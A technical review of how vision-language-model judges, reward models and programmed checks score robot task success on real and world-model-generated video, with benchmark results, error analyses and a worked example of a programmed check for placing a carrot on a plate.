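All methods that judge success from a written instruction are limited by what the instruction leaves out. "Open the drawer", for example, gives no distance. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, analysed 413 failed episodes in which a coding agent controlled simulated robots from the instruction alone. In some, the agent had pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres, but the benchmark's check required more than 140. Li and colleagues report that 79 of the failures came from a criterion that the instruction did not state and 19 from a check that contradicted the instruction, which together make up 24% of the failures.

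In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, 54 millimetres is enough, so every one of those drawers would have passed. A judge that receives only the task sentence has to choose its own threshold, and its verdict may differ from the label even when it has read the footage correctly. Accuracy measured against such labels therefore has a ceiling below 100%, which can be raised by writing the success condition into the prompt but not by using a more capable VLM.

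A model's verdict on a video can change when the instruction is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. Li and colleagues describe a test by Jeung and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.1 scored robot videos under several paraphrases of the instruction. When only the vocabulary changed, GPT-5.1 rated 15.3% of 613 videos as a failure under one wording and a success under another. When the paraphrase shifted between describing the action and describing the goal, its verdict changed for 30.0% of 834 videos. Reward models trained for robots were much more stable.

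### FailBench

Developers usually test a judge on their own laboratory's data. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) instead collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two with simulated ones. They kept the sources' outcome labels, inspected about a quarter of the clips by hand, and replaced any clips whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally while a policy or a human operator attempted the task, and the rest were staged or edited into recordings.

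FailBench reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: how often the judge accepts real successes and how often it rejects real failures. In terms of the hit rate $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t + (1-f)}{2}.$$

A judge that guesses, or always gives the same answer, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Always giving the same answer can still score well on plain accuracy when one outcome dominates the test set. RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to analyse robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set of 960 failures and 244 successes, where answering "failure" every time would score 79.7%. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same dataset, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

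| Detector | Kind | All sources | Staged failures (RoboFAC data) | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General VLM | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General VLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (thinking) | General VLM | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Robot reward model | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
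| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 detectors, is wrong about one time in four. A judge with constant error rates weakens the learning signal by multiplying the gradient of the mean reward by $t - f$, which equals $2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$. This factor is 0.54 at Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy of 0.77, and 0.20 at a balanced accuracy of 0.60. The hypothetical judge described earlier, with $t=0.7$ and $f=0.1$, would score 0.80, higher than any detector in the table. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, but FailBench does not include them.

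All five purpose-built detectors scored below the base models they were fine-tuned from, and below every general VLM except the smallest. RoboReward-8B scored 5.7 points below its base model. Guardian nearly matched its base model, but only because of two sources taken from Guardian's own benchmarks. On the other 11 sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639.

Other detectors show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. According to Li and colleagues, SuccessVQA kept a balanced accuracy of about 90% on a real robot's gear insertion from a new camera angle, but reached only 62% on unfamiliar first-person videos of people. They also cite RoboJev-27B, a judge that scored 95.2% on held-out episodes from an environment in its training data. On robots and laboratories outside that data, it was slightly worse than its base model at ranking successes above failures.

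A judge with a poor average can still be good enough to train on. Li and colleagues report that training a real WidowX arm on RoboReward's scores raised pick-and-place success from 5% to 50% over 20 trials, compared with 75% using rewards from a human. Drawer-opening success rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% using human rewards. This fits the earlier result that noisy verdicts can improve a policy as long as $t$ exceeds $f$, though two tasks on one arm don't show how often a new task would meet that condition.

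### Motion is easier to judge than contact

The hardest real footage in FailBench shows assembly work on a standard task board, such as inserting and twisting small parts. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52 there, and none exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison. A score of 0.60 on 124 clips has a standard error of about 0.04, and because it is also the best of 13 scores, it is not much better than guessing. In later runs, Gemma reached 0.61 on the full frames and 0.65 when Navasardyan and colleagues blacked out everything outside the relevant region.

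An object moving across the table changes many pixels over many frames, but whether a peg is fully seated or the fingers have closed on a part can depend on a few dozen pixels in a shot framed to show the whole workspace, and the gripper often blocks the view. In one example from Navasardyan and colleagues, a robot had to put grapes in a box. From one camera, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws, but two other views showed them still lying on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

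This explanation fits the scores, but Navasardyan and colleagues did not test it directly. They inspected a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol and did not label the clips by type of evidence, so the assembly source may be hard for other reasons, such as unfamiliar parts. The errors they inspected also suggest that models tend to judge ambiguous footage as success. In one trace, Gemma found no reason to believe the attempt had failed and judged a failed stack successful. RoboReward-8B marked all 30 clips from one source as successes, though that source contains only failures.

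More reasoning is unlikely to fix this, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones (an average of 1,868 characters, compared with 1,464). A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, but the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly. Cropping helped a little more. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini draw a box around the part of the scene that would show whether the task had succeeded, then judge only that part. This raised its balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 right ones wrong. The gain on assembly was about two points.

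### The cost of removing false alarms

Balanced accuracy weighs false alarms and missed successes equally, although false alarms do more harm early in training, when most attempts fail.

The VLM observer in *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a benchmark for two-armed robots, is an extreme case of inaccurate judging. It uses images from an ordinary simulator to check whether a robot program did its job. In one test, it passed 61 of 101 failed runs (60%) and 16 of 29 successful ones (55%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.47. Used as a reward, it would have rewarded failures at a slightly higher rate than successes. The accompanying text describes the opposite bias, a tendency to report too many errors, but the counts add up to 101 failures only if the 61 are failures that the observer passed.

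Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy to make a simulated robot fit a nut over a peg, using only an untuned VLM's verdicts as the reward. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task in any of five runs. The VLM often gave false alarms, judging the attempt successful as soon as the robot had picked up the nut.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction and leaves the model unchanged. It starts with a few successful demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks. Cutting each one off after every frame produces many short clips, of which only those that reach the end show a completed task. Another VLM then receives some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

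$$(1-f) + 0.01\,t.$$

Because $t$ has such a small weight, the score favors removing one point of false alarms even if that loses up to 100 points of hits. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Demo2Reward repeats the search from several starting points to avoid getting stuck there. Some of the winning instructions describe the scene incorrectly, including one that describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge sees it as red next to the gripper.

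On a task in which the robot moves a can, tuning cut the false-alarm rate from 26.1% to 0% and the hit rate from 100% to 68.8%. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.84. But if these rates held for a policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts, the share of its rewards going to successes would rise from 17% to 100%.

The measured rates are optimistic, because they come from the same clips that Demo2Reward used for tuning. The negative clips are all unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so none shows a missed grasp or a dropped can. The training results are better evidence. In simulation, policies trained with the tuned judge did better than those trained with the untuned one, by up to 40%. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the tuned judge worked about as well as a hand-written success criterion. Across three training runs on the arm, the policy trained with the tuned judge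 succeeded about 20% more often after roughly 100 episodes than the one trained with the untuned judge.

Other content in the prompt can also affect a judge's verdict. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, found that judges abandoned correct verdicts more often when a log line beside the frames falsely indicated progress than when the line was neutral. The difference was 10 to 35 points, depending on the judge.

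### A fixed judge under training

The robots and people in FailBench's clips were not trying to get high scores from these judges, but training pushes a policy towards whatever its judge scores highly.

Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that has to open the middle of several drawers. Their starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time. They continued training it with different rewards and read the true outcome from the simulator's state. Then they ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each table row that has hardware results.

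| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |

Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Someone tracking only the success rate would have missed the increase in failures. The hardware trials show the same pattern, with a gap of 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and true completion. There were few trials, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

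An accuracy test before training would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, this falls to 54%, little better than chance. Most failures are attempts that make very little progress, which Robometer scores low, so the overall figure hides how poorly it separates the other failures from successes.

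To explain which outcomes grow, Luo and colleagues use a standard result for training that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy produces each rollout $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\hat{r}(\tau)/\beta}.$$

When the penalty is strong, so that training changes little, the share $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ grows at the rate

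$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{r} \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{r}].$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average across all the starting policy's attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both far above the 0.32 average for all attempts, so both become more common. These figures imply that the other failures average about 0.18. Assuming every attempt earns the average reward for its type and $1/\beta$ is 2, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured values were 27% and 25%, which is close, but I chose the 2 to match the size of the change.

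The comparison of averages can also be used as a test before training. A developer runs a batch of attempts with the starting policy, labels each one, scores it with the judge, and checks whether any kind of failure earns a higher average score than the attempts it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts in Luo and colleagues' studies, against 5,040 for one training run, and people can label the attempts from video. The test was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube stood nearby. They predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong, and wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The evidence covers only two tasks, and the test can catch only the kinds of failure that the starting policy already produces.

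Harder optimisation can also reverse the gain in success. When wrong-drawer attempts score highest, a policy that concentrates on top-scoring behaviour makes more of them and succeeds less often. Luo and colleagues saw success fall this way in two runs of a more restricted training method.

They also found a fix, which was to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position after each attempt, render the frames again, and have Robometer score the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix requires a simulator that stores object positions, and a video world model doesn't store them.

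A fixed judge can also become less reliable when the policy trains on correct labels. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) examines a robot that places an object on a tray and sometimes leaves it hovering. The policy trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed. Li and colleagues report that its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and that hovers which the VLM judge accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But the share of hovers that the judge accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. More of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, where the camera gave weaker evidence of the gap. A false-alarm rate measured on the starting policy would therefore have been too low for the trained one.

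When an agent builds on its judge's verdicts, the errors can accumulate. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent in the SEAR benchmark that had to make its own success detector for simulated robot tasks and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector later declared success on 699 rollouts and was wrong about 91% of them. Each verdict ended the attempt, and the agent saved the verdict to memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

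## How accurately models judge task success in generated footage

Real footage shows what the robot's actions caused, so testers can check a judge's verdict against one known outcome. For a generated clip, they could use either the outcome it shows or the outcome the same actions would have had in the true environment. If a carrot in the clip moves onto a plate by itself, a judge that reports it on the plate is right about the clip but wrong about what the actions would have done. An accuracy figure for generated footage therefore means little unless readers know which outcome the testers used.

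### The same judge on true and generated video

Testers can separate the world model's errors from the judge's by starting with recorded attempts whose outcomes are known. They give the world model each attempt's first frame and actions, then show the same judge both the real clip and the generated one. If a person also writes down what each generated clip shows, testers can make four comparisons.

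| What the testers compare | With | What disagreement measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the true clip | True outcome | Judge error on ordinary footage |
| Judge's verdict on the generated clip | True outcome | Judge error and simulator error together |
| Person's reading of the generated clip | True outcome | Simulator error |
| Judge's verdict on the generated clip | Person's reading of it | Judge error on generated footage |

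*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's success judgments with the true outcomes recorded in a simulator's state, which required no human judges. The test used 256 five-second clips of a simulated humanoid robot doing 22 kinds of tabletop task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received 12 frames from each clip and a success criterion written for the task. Its judgments matched the simulator's outcomes on 81.6% of the original clips. On generated clips of the same actions, they matched on 64.5% for one world model and 66.4% for another.

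Both world models build on the same video generator but receive actions differently. One takes the robot's joint positions as numbers, and the other takes a rendered video, with depth information, of the robot making the commanded motion. The rendered version produces much more accurate images, with about a fifth of the squared pixel error on other clips from the same simulator. But it led to only five more correct verdicts out of 256, which could easily be chance.

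It is tempting to read the drop of 15 to 17 points as simulator error, but the two automatic comparisons can't establish that. Suppose that GPT-5.4 reads generated clips exactly as well as true ones, and let $s$ be the share of generated clips that show the wrong outcome. The verdict matches the true outcome if clip and judge are both right or both wrong, so for the better world model

$$0.816\,(1-s) + 0.184\,s = 0.664,$$

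which gives $s \approx 0.24$. For the other model, $s$ is about 0.27. Now suppose instead that every generated clip shows the right outcome. Then GPT-5.4 misreads 34 to 36% of generated clips, nearly twice its error rate on true ones. Both accounts fit the data equally well, and the truth is probably some mixture. Kim and colleagues say themselves that their accuracy figures reflect both video quality and judge reliability. A person's reading of the generated clips would settle it.

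Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of the judge's ordinary mistakes. From the 209 true clips that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly, they chose 80 successes and 80 failures. On two sets of generated versions of these clips, its accuracy was 70.6% and 75.0%. Since it had judged all 160 true clips correctly, at least a quarter of its verdicts became wrong when generated video replaced true video. Some of that change would probably have occurred anyway. They queried GPT-5.4 only once per clip, so a few of the 209 correct answers must have been lucky, and it would be unlikely to get all of them right a second time.

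### Which way the errors lean

Kim and colleagues counted missed successes and false alarms separately in a second test on RoboLab, a simulator that imitates a common real-robot set-up. The test included 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. They added 20 frames to the end of each generated clip, with the robot holding its final pose, so that falling or settling objects could come to rest.

With the world model that receives numbers, GPT-5.4 accepted none of the 50 successes and one of the 50 failures. With the rendered robot, it accepted 18 successes and two failures. In both cases, nearly all of its errors were successes that it judged to be failures. A policy can't learn from the rewards in the first world model, because a successful attempt is no more likely to earn one than a failed attempt.

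In the second case, if a policy succeeded in 5% of attempts, about two thirds of its rewards would be false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 4%. The hit rate is 36%, so 100 attempts would produce an average of 1.8 true rewards and 3.8 false ones. The 4% figure is based on two false alarms, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

Kim and colleagues' examples suggest why successful attempts are judged failures in generated video. The model that receives numbers often keeps the scene looking right but moves the robot weakly or to the wrong place. If the hand never reaches the mug, a judge that reports failure is right about the clip. The errors would then come mostly from the world model. But Kim and colleagues report no RoboLab score for true video, so GPT-5.4 may also have been too strict about these tasks.

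The test may overstate the world models' accuracy. The actions come from policies that were watching the true scene, so they can carry hints about the outcome. A robot that has dropped a cup may reach for it again, while one that holds it moves on to the shelf. A world model could infer the outcome from these later actions without predicting the grasp correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove these correlations. During training in a generated world, the policy reacts to generated frames, so it moves on if the cup appears to be in its hand, even if the grasp would really have failed.

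### Calibration on real clips

An easier check is to test the judge on real video and then use it on generated video. Wu and Gao (2026) did this in *OSCAR* for a world model that receives the robot's motion as a moving stick figure. They showed GPT-5 a set of 100 real clips, with 32 frames from each. Human labels marked 50 clips as successes and 50 as failures. GPT-5 matched the human label on 78 clips, with a recall of 0.66 (the share of successes it accepted) and a specificity of 0.90 (the share of failures it rejected). In the terms used earlier, $t = 0.66$ and $f = 0.10$, almost the same as the invented judge with 0.7 and 0.1. Its balanced accuracy of 0.78 is also close to that of the best detector on FailBench.

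Wu and Gao then used the judge to evaluate seven robot policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests general-purpose policies on physical arms. They replayed the recorded actions from 455 rollouts across 65 sessions through OSCAR and had GPT-5 score the generated videos. The resulting success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 1.73 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.85 across policies. With only seven policies, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.98.

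Such a small average gap is rather surprising for a judge that misses a third of successes. If the generated videos all showed the true outcome, the judge would report a success rate of $0.10 + 0.56p$ for a policy that succeeds at rate $p$. A policy at 50% would score 38%. The misses and false alarms cancel only near 23%. So either the real success rates were close to that figure, or another error offset the judge's errors, such as videos that showed success where the robot failed. Wu and Gao compare success rates per policy and don't give a table of clip-by-clip verdicts, which could distinguish these explanations. For training, the clip-by-clip errors matter most, because each rollout gets its own reward.

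Testing the judge on the 100 real clips also can't establish that it is reliable on generated ones, because real clips contain no generation artefacts. In a generated failure, for instance, the fingers may blur into the object, and a judge that reliably recognises clean misses may guess when it can't see the contact. Kim and colleagues' results show how far agreement with the true outcome can fall when the footage changes but the judge and actions stay the same.

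### What WorldGym's estimates got wrong

Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge and the world model separately and then together. They first gave the judge, GPT-4o, videos with known outcomes from the LIBERO simulator and a real robot. It recognised most successes and very rarely marked a failure as a success. An earlier prompt, which supplied only the first and last frame, did much worse. Its accuracy on the four groups of LIBERO tasks was 0.59, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.63 on simulator video, and 0.65, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.83 on generated video.

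On those figures, GPT-4o did better on generated footage, averaging 0.76 against 0.69, the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result. But Quevedo and colleagues don't state where the labels for the generated clips came from. If people labelled what the clips showed, the 0.76 excludes simulator error, and the two studies measured different things.

They then ran OpenVLA, a robot policy, inside the world model and compared the success rate GPT-4o judged there with the policy's success rate in LIBERO, which is another simulator, not a physical robot. They also created three bad policies, whose behaviour the world model had not seen in training, by adding random noise to OpenVLA's actions.

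| Policy and tasks | True success in LIBERO | Success reported in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA, average of the four | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

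For the familiar policy, the world model and judge together miss successes, most of all on the Long tasks, as expected if simulator errors accumulate. For the noisy policies, they reward attempts that would fail in reality. At noise 0.1, at most 9 of every 50 rewards can belong to attempts that would really have succeeded, so at least 82% are false.

The judge's ordinary errors can hardly explain this. The noisiest policy never succeeds, yet the judge reported a success rate of 0.12 for it, so the judge's false-alarm rate is probably about 12%. Even with a perfect hit rate, the judge should then report about 0.20 for the policy that succeeds 9% of the time, but it reported 0.50. The standard errors are large, about 0.15 on each reported rate, but the most likely explanation is that the generated footage often showed successes that the actions would not have produced in reality. Quevedo and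 colleagues also conclude that the world model tends to hallucinate success when actions are unfamiliar.

They emphasise that the rankings are preserved, but this is true only within each group of rows, not across groups. The intact policy averages 0.42, lower than the 0.50 for the policy with noise 0.1, although the intact policy succeeds about seven times as often in LIBERO. This difference is within the margin of error. If it is real, it is a case of model exploitation, and a training run that explored noisy actions could be rewarded for keeping them.

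GPT-4o's prompt could make this worse. Because the video is low-resolution, the prompt includes an instruction to disregard the identity of objects where necessary. For example, putting any object in the basket counts as success. This is reasonable for a policy that usually picks the right object, but a judge following it would also pass a robot that picks the wrong one, or a video in which a carrot turns into something else on the way to the basket.

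### Success bias

Success bias is the tendency of a world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations to show success even after bad actions. It can occur even when the model fits its training data well. Suppose the carrot is lifted in 98% of the training clips where the gripper closes roughly on it, and the model can't resolve the last centimetre between finger and carrot. Showing the carrot lifted in 98% of such clips then matches the training data perfectly. If a policy in training misses by a centimetre half the time, the model can't distinguish those misses from good grasps. It still shows the carrot rising in 98% of clips, so the policy has no incentive to close the remaining gap.

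Quevedo and colleagues' results with noisy policies fit this account. Their world model was trained on rollouts of the OpenVLA policy without added noise. That policy often failed, so the training data included its usual failures but not those caused by noise. In one generated clip, a stove turns red before the gripper has switched it on.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. Its world model, Prophet, was trained on a large mixture of robot recordings and then on BRIDGE, a collection of real-robot demonstrations. Although the BRIDGE clips used in training all showed successes, Prophet generated believable failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. On LIBERO, small changes to the actions led to missed grasps, contorted arm poses and contact with the wrong objects.

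This shows that a world model can learn to depict failure without seeing failures in the last stage of its training, possibly because the earlier recordings contained some. But Zhang and colleagues present selected examples and no counts, so we can't tell how often Prophet shows a failure when the same actions would really fail. Some examples are also easy. An arm that stops ten centimetres short fails in any video that follows its motion faithfully, whereas success bias causes errors in near misses, where the arm is in about the right place and the outcome depends on contact. The LIBERO version had also trained on policy rollouts, which probably included failures.

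While recording demonstrations of a robot pulling a tissue from a box, the operators sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through, and Prophet's rollouts sometimes show similar adjustments. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of how faithfully the model captures its data. But it makes rewards based on the rollouts less reliable, because an object that shifts into a better position without the robot's help can make an attempt that should fail succeed in the generated video.

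### Missed successes against passed failures

The studies disagree about the direction of error for at least three reasons. One is what the generator shows when its prediction of an action's effect is uncertain. If the model follows actions only weakly, the object stays where it is and the judge records a failure, as in RoboLab. If the model moves the arm convincingly and fills in the contact from successful training examples, the judge records a false success, as seems to have happened with the noisy policies.

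The policy being judged also affects which errors are likely. Most of OpenVLA's ordinary attempts succeeded, so there were more opportunities for missed successes than for false positives. Nearly every attempt by the noisy policies failed, so almost any error had to be a false positive.

The wording of the prompt may also affect how strictly a model judges. Wu and Gao tell GPT-5 to answer success only if the robot has fully completed the task, and its judgments are strict. In one example, the generated robot reaches and moves the food it should put on a plate. The human evaluator credits partial progress, but GPT-5 records a failure. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for the tissue task includes the line "Do not give a success easily", although it accepts a partial pull. On real footage, untuned VLMs more often erred in the other direction, calling failures successes, as in FailBench and in Gumbsch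 and colleagues' nut task. None of these studies varied the prompt while holding the generated footage fixed, so it is unclear how much of the strictness comes from the wording. No wording can help, though, when the clip clearly shows a success that the actions would not have produced, with no visible trace of the error.

For LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues used the paired design to train a judge instead of testing one. A judge trained on simulator video worked less well on Prophet's video, so they ran identical action sequences in the simulator and in Prophet, and trained a second judge to predict the simulator's outcome from Prophet's frames. This applies Talvitie's remedy from the Shooter game to video. The second judge learns to predict what the actions would have caused, so it can reject a clip in which the carrot is on the plate if the frames still show that the fingers missed. By the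 definitions used here, this is a judge error that usefully cancels a simulator error. But the pairing requires a working simulator of the task, and even on LIBERO, which has one, Zhang and colleagues report that the rewards were noisy and that the stability of the training signal varied from task to task.

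## Programmed checks, human labels and state readouts

Zhang and colleagues could train a judge to correct for Prophet's mistakes because code in LIBERO can check the true outcome. Such checks take little compute and return the same result every time, but a generated world supplies only some of the inputs they need, so developers have to recover the rest or do without them.

### How SIMA 2's attempts get their scores

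SIMA 2, the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, receives the screen image and acts through keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025) scores the agent's attempts in one of three ways, depending on what the environment exposes.

In research environments and in Minecraft, code reads the true state. For the task "lift the cube", it can check the cube's stored position. Commercial games rarely expose their state, so the team writes rules about the screen and the agent's inputs. Text-recognition software looks for pop-ups and menu text, and other rules test pixel colours or the keys the agent pressed. Each rule must be written by hand, but it can score any number of attempts. If no rule is easy to write, people watch the video and rate it. The team collects five independent ratings per video because raters don't always agree.

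On-screen text can appear by accident. An agent that flicks through menus at random will eventually open the map, and a rule that fires on the first detection would count this as success at "open the map". For tasks where it makes sense, the text must therefore stay on screen for several seconds, which rewards the agent for stopping once it is done. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completion. Other tasks are chained, so the agent gets the next instruction only after completing the previous task. The check then determines when each task ends as well as its score, and a false detection would give the agent its next instruction too early.

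The same kind of function supplies rewards for training. After imitation learning, the SIMA Team continues with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Each task has a saved game state where the attempt starts, an instruction, and a verification function that gives the reward if it confirms success. Some tasks add smaller rewards along the way, and in others the agent earns a reward for correctly answering a question about a screenshot.

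To get enough tasks, the team placed contractors in random game states and asked them what a player could do from there. It also ran the verification functions over all its recordings of human play. When a function detected that a player had just reached a goal, the team paired that moment with a nearby game state to make a new task. It kept only tasks that a person could finish within the time limit.

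### Which checks still work in a generated world

Rules about actions carry over unchanged to generated worlds, because the agent's key presses or motor commands are inputs to the world model and the developer knows them exactly. The limit on actions after completion also works, provided that another method determines when the task was complete.

A world generated by a video model has no game state for code to read. Rules that check on-screen text still run, but finding the text is weaker evidence that the event happened. In an ordinary game, the program that announces a new item also adds it to the inventory. A video model trained on footage of that game may draw the announcement because it usually follows a certain movement, even though there is no inventory. A photorealistic street scene has no menus to check.

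Requiring the success state to persist filters out flicker, such as a carrot that appears on the plate for three frames and vanishes, but it still passes a stable hallucination in which the carrot jumps to the plate and stays there.

A verifiable task consists of an instruction, a start state and a verification function. The instruction carries over to a generated world, but the start state carries over only partly. A saved game restores everything, including the contents of a closed drawer. A generated world starts from a prompt or an image, and two rollouts from the same image may put different things in the drawer. Generated worlds also lack a verification function, and writing one in code requires a state readout.

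### Decoding the robot and the objects

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes a video world model for two-armed robots that also decodes the robot's own state. Many robot policies need joint angles as well as images, and a video doesn't contain them. The commanded angles are a poor substitute because contact forces can push a real arm away from them. The developers therefore froze the trained video model and added a small transformer. Its inputs are a weighted sum of the activations from all the video model's layers, recent joint states, and past and planned actions. For each frame it outputs seven joint angles and a gripper opening for each arm, 16 numbers in total.

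The decoder was tested through its effect on policy evaluation. The same policy ran in the world model and on the physical robot, with 20 episodes for each of six tasks. With the decoder, 81% of simulated outcomes matched the real ones, against 74% without it, a difference of about eight episodes in 120. The share of real successes that also succeeded in simulation rose from 67% to 82%. These figures support the decoder's usefulness but don't measure its error in degrees. The average success rate in the world model was within one percentage point of the real robot's, although about one episode in five ended differently, so false and missed successes must have nearly cancelled out.

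Joint angles tell a programmed check whether the gripper is open and, through the arm's geometry, where the fingertips are. They don't locate the carrot. For that, a developer can run ordinary vision software on the generated frames. A tracker marks the carrot's pixels, and a depth estimator gives its distance $Z$ from the camera. If the carrot's centre is in pixel column $u$, its sideways position is

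$$X = \frac{(u - u_0)\,Z}{f},$$

where $u_0$ is the middle column and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A frame 256 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has $f \approx 222$. At a distance of 80 centimetres, one pixel then covers 3.6 millimetres, so a tracker that is five pixels off misplaces the carrot by 1.8 centimetres. A depth estimate that is 3% off misplaces it by 2.4 centimetres along the line of sight. For a cup or a tool, a pose estimator can fit a known three-dimensional shape to the image, which gives the object's orientation as well.

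A probe estimates an object's position from the world model's activations instead of its frames. It is a small model, often a single matrix $W$ and an offset $b$, which a developer fits so that $Wh + b$ is close to the object's known position $s$ for activations $h$. Fitting it requires examples with measured positions, for instance from a physics simulator. A probe outputs coordinates for any activations, even when the object has dissolved into a smear in the generated scene, so a success check that uses a probe also needs to test whether the object still exists.

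### A programmed check for the carrot

Suppose these tools supply four quantities for every frame: the positions of the carrot's centre, the plate's centre and the midpoint between the fingertips, and the gripper's opening from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). A check for "put the carrot on the plate" could then require every condition in the table below. Distances are horizontal unless marked as heights, and the thresholds are illustrative.

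| Part | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | In the first frame, the carrot is more than 10 cm from the plate's centre | A task that is already complete |
| Carrying | Whenever the carrot moves more than 1 cm between two frames, it is within 1.5 cm of the fingertip midpoint in both | A carrot that moves by itself |
| End | In each of the last 20 frames, the carrot is within 3 cm of the plate's centre and at most 3 cm above the plate, and the gripper opening is above 0.8 | A carrot that is beside the plate, still held or there only briefly |

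The carrying condition rejects the carrot that jumps to the plate, because just before the jump it lies far from the fingers.

Small readout errors can make the check fail a good attempt or pass a bad one. If the footage shows a good placement with the carrot 2 centimetres from the plate's centre, the five-pixel tracking error can turn 2 centimetres into 3.8, and the check returns failure. A false success can occur when the fingers close 2 centimetres to the left of the carrot and the generated carrot rises with them anyway. With an exact readout, this attempt fails the carrying condition. If the readout puts the carrot 0.8 centimetres closer to the fingers, the measured distance is 1.2 centimetres and the attempt passes.

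Requiring the carrot to pass the distance test in all 20 frames can make readout noise more harmful. If the readout error along the line between the two centres is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a carrot 2 centimetres off centre passes in 68% of frames. If the errors are also independent from frame to frame, it passes all 20 about once in 2,000 attempts, and even a perfectly centred carrot does so about 6% of the time. Game menus don't cause this problem, because a game draws its text cleanly in every frame.

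Averaging the 20 positions before applying the threshold cuts the standard deviation to about 0.45 centimetres, and the carrot that is 2 centimetres off centre then passes 99% of the time. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same in every frame, such as one caused by a wrong estimate of the camera's angle.

### Accurate readings of a wrong picture

A state readout adds its own errors and can't correct the simulator's. Even a perfect tracker gives only the carrot's position in the generated frame, which is wrong if the simulator moved the carrot incorrectly.

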